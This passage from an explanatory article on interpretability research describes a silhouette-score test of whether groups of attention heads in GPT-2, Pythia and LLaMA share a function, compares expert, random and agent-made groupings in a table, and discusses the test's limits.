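They used these distances to evaluate groups of heads that supposedly share a function. Let *a* be a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

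(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the researchers average this over all the heads. If *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.25, the score is 0.2, which means that the head is 20 percent closer to its own group than to the next one. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group.

| Task and model | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups (average) | Single pass (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
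| Names, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored much higher than random ones, which suggests that the distance measures something real. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. But even the experts' groups scored low on a scale that goes up to 1, so either the accepted groups are loose or the distance is crude.

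The distance may not reliably show whether two heads have the same function. Two idle heads would count as the same because exchanging them changes nothing. Two heads in different layers could do the same job and still count as different, because each was trained to process the activations of its own layer.

The test can refute the claim that certain heads share a function, but not a claim about what that function is. A group of heads that copy names would get the same score if someone labelled them punctuation detectors, so checking the label still requires somebody to translate it into a prediction. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.
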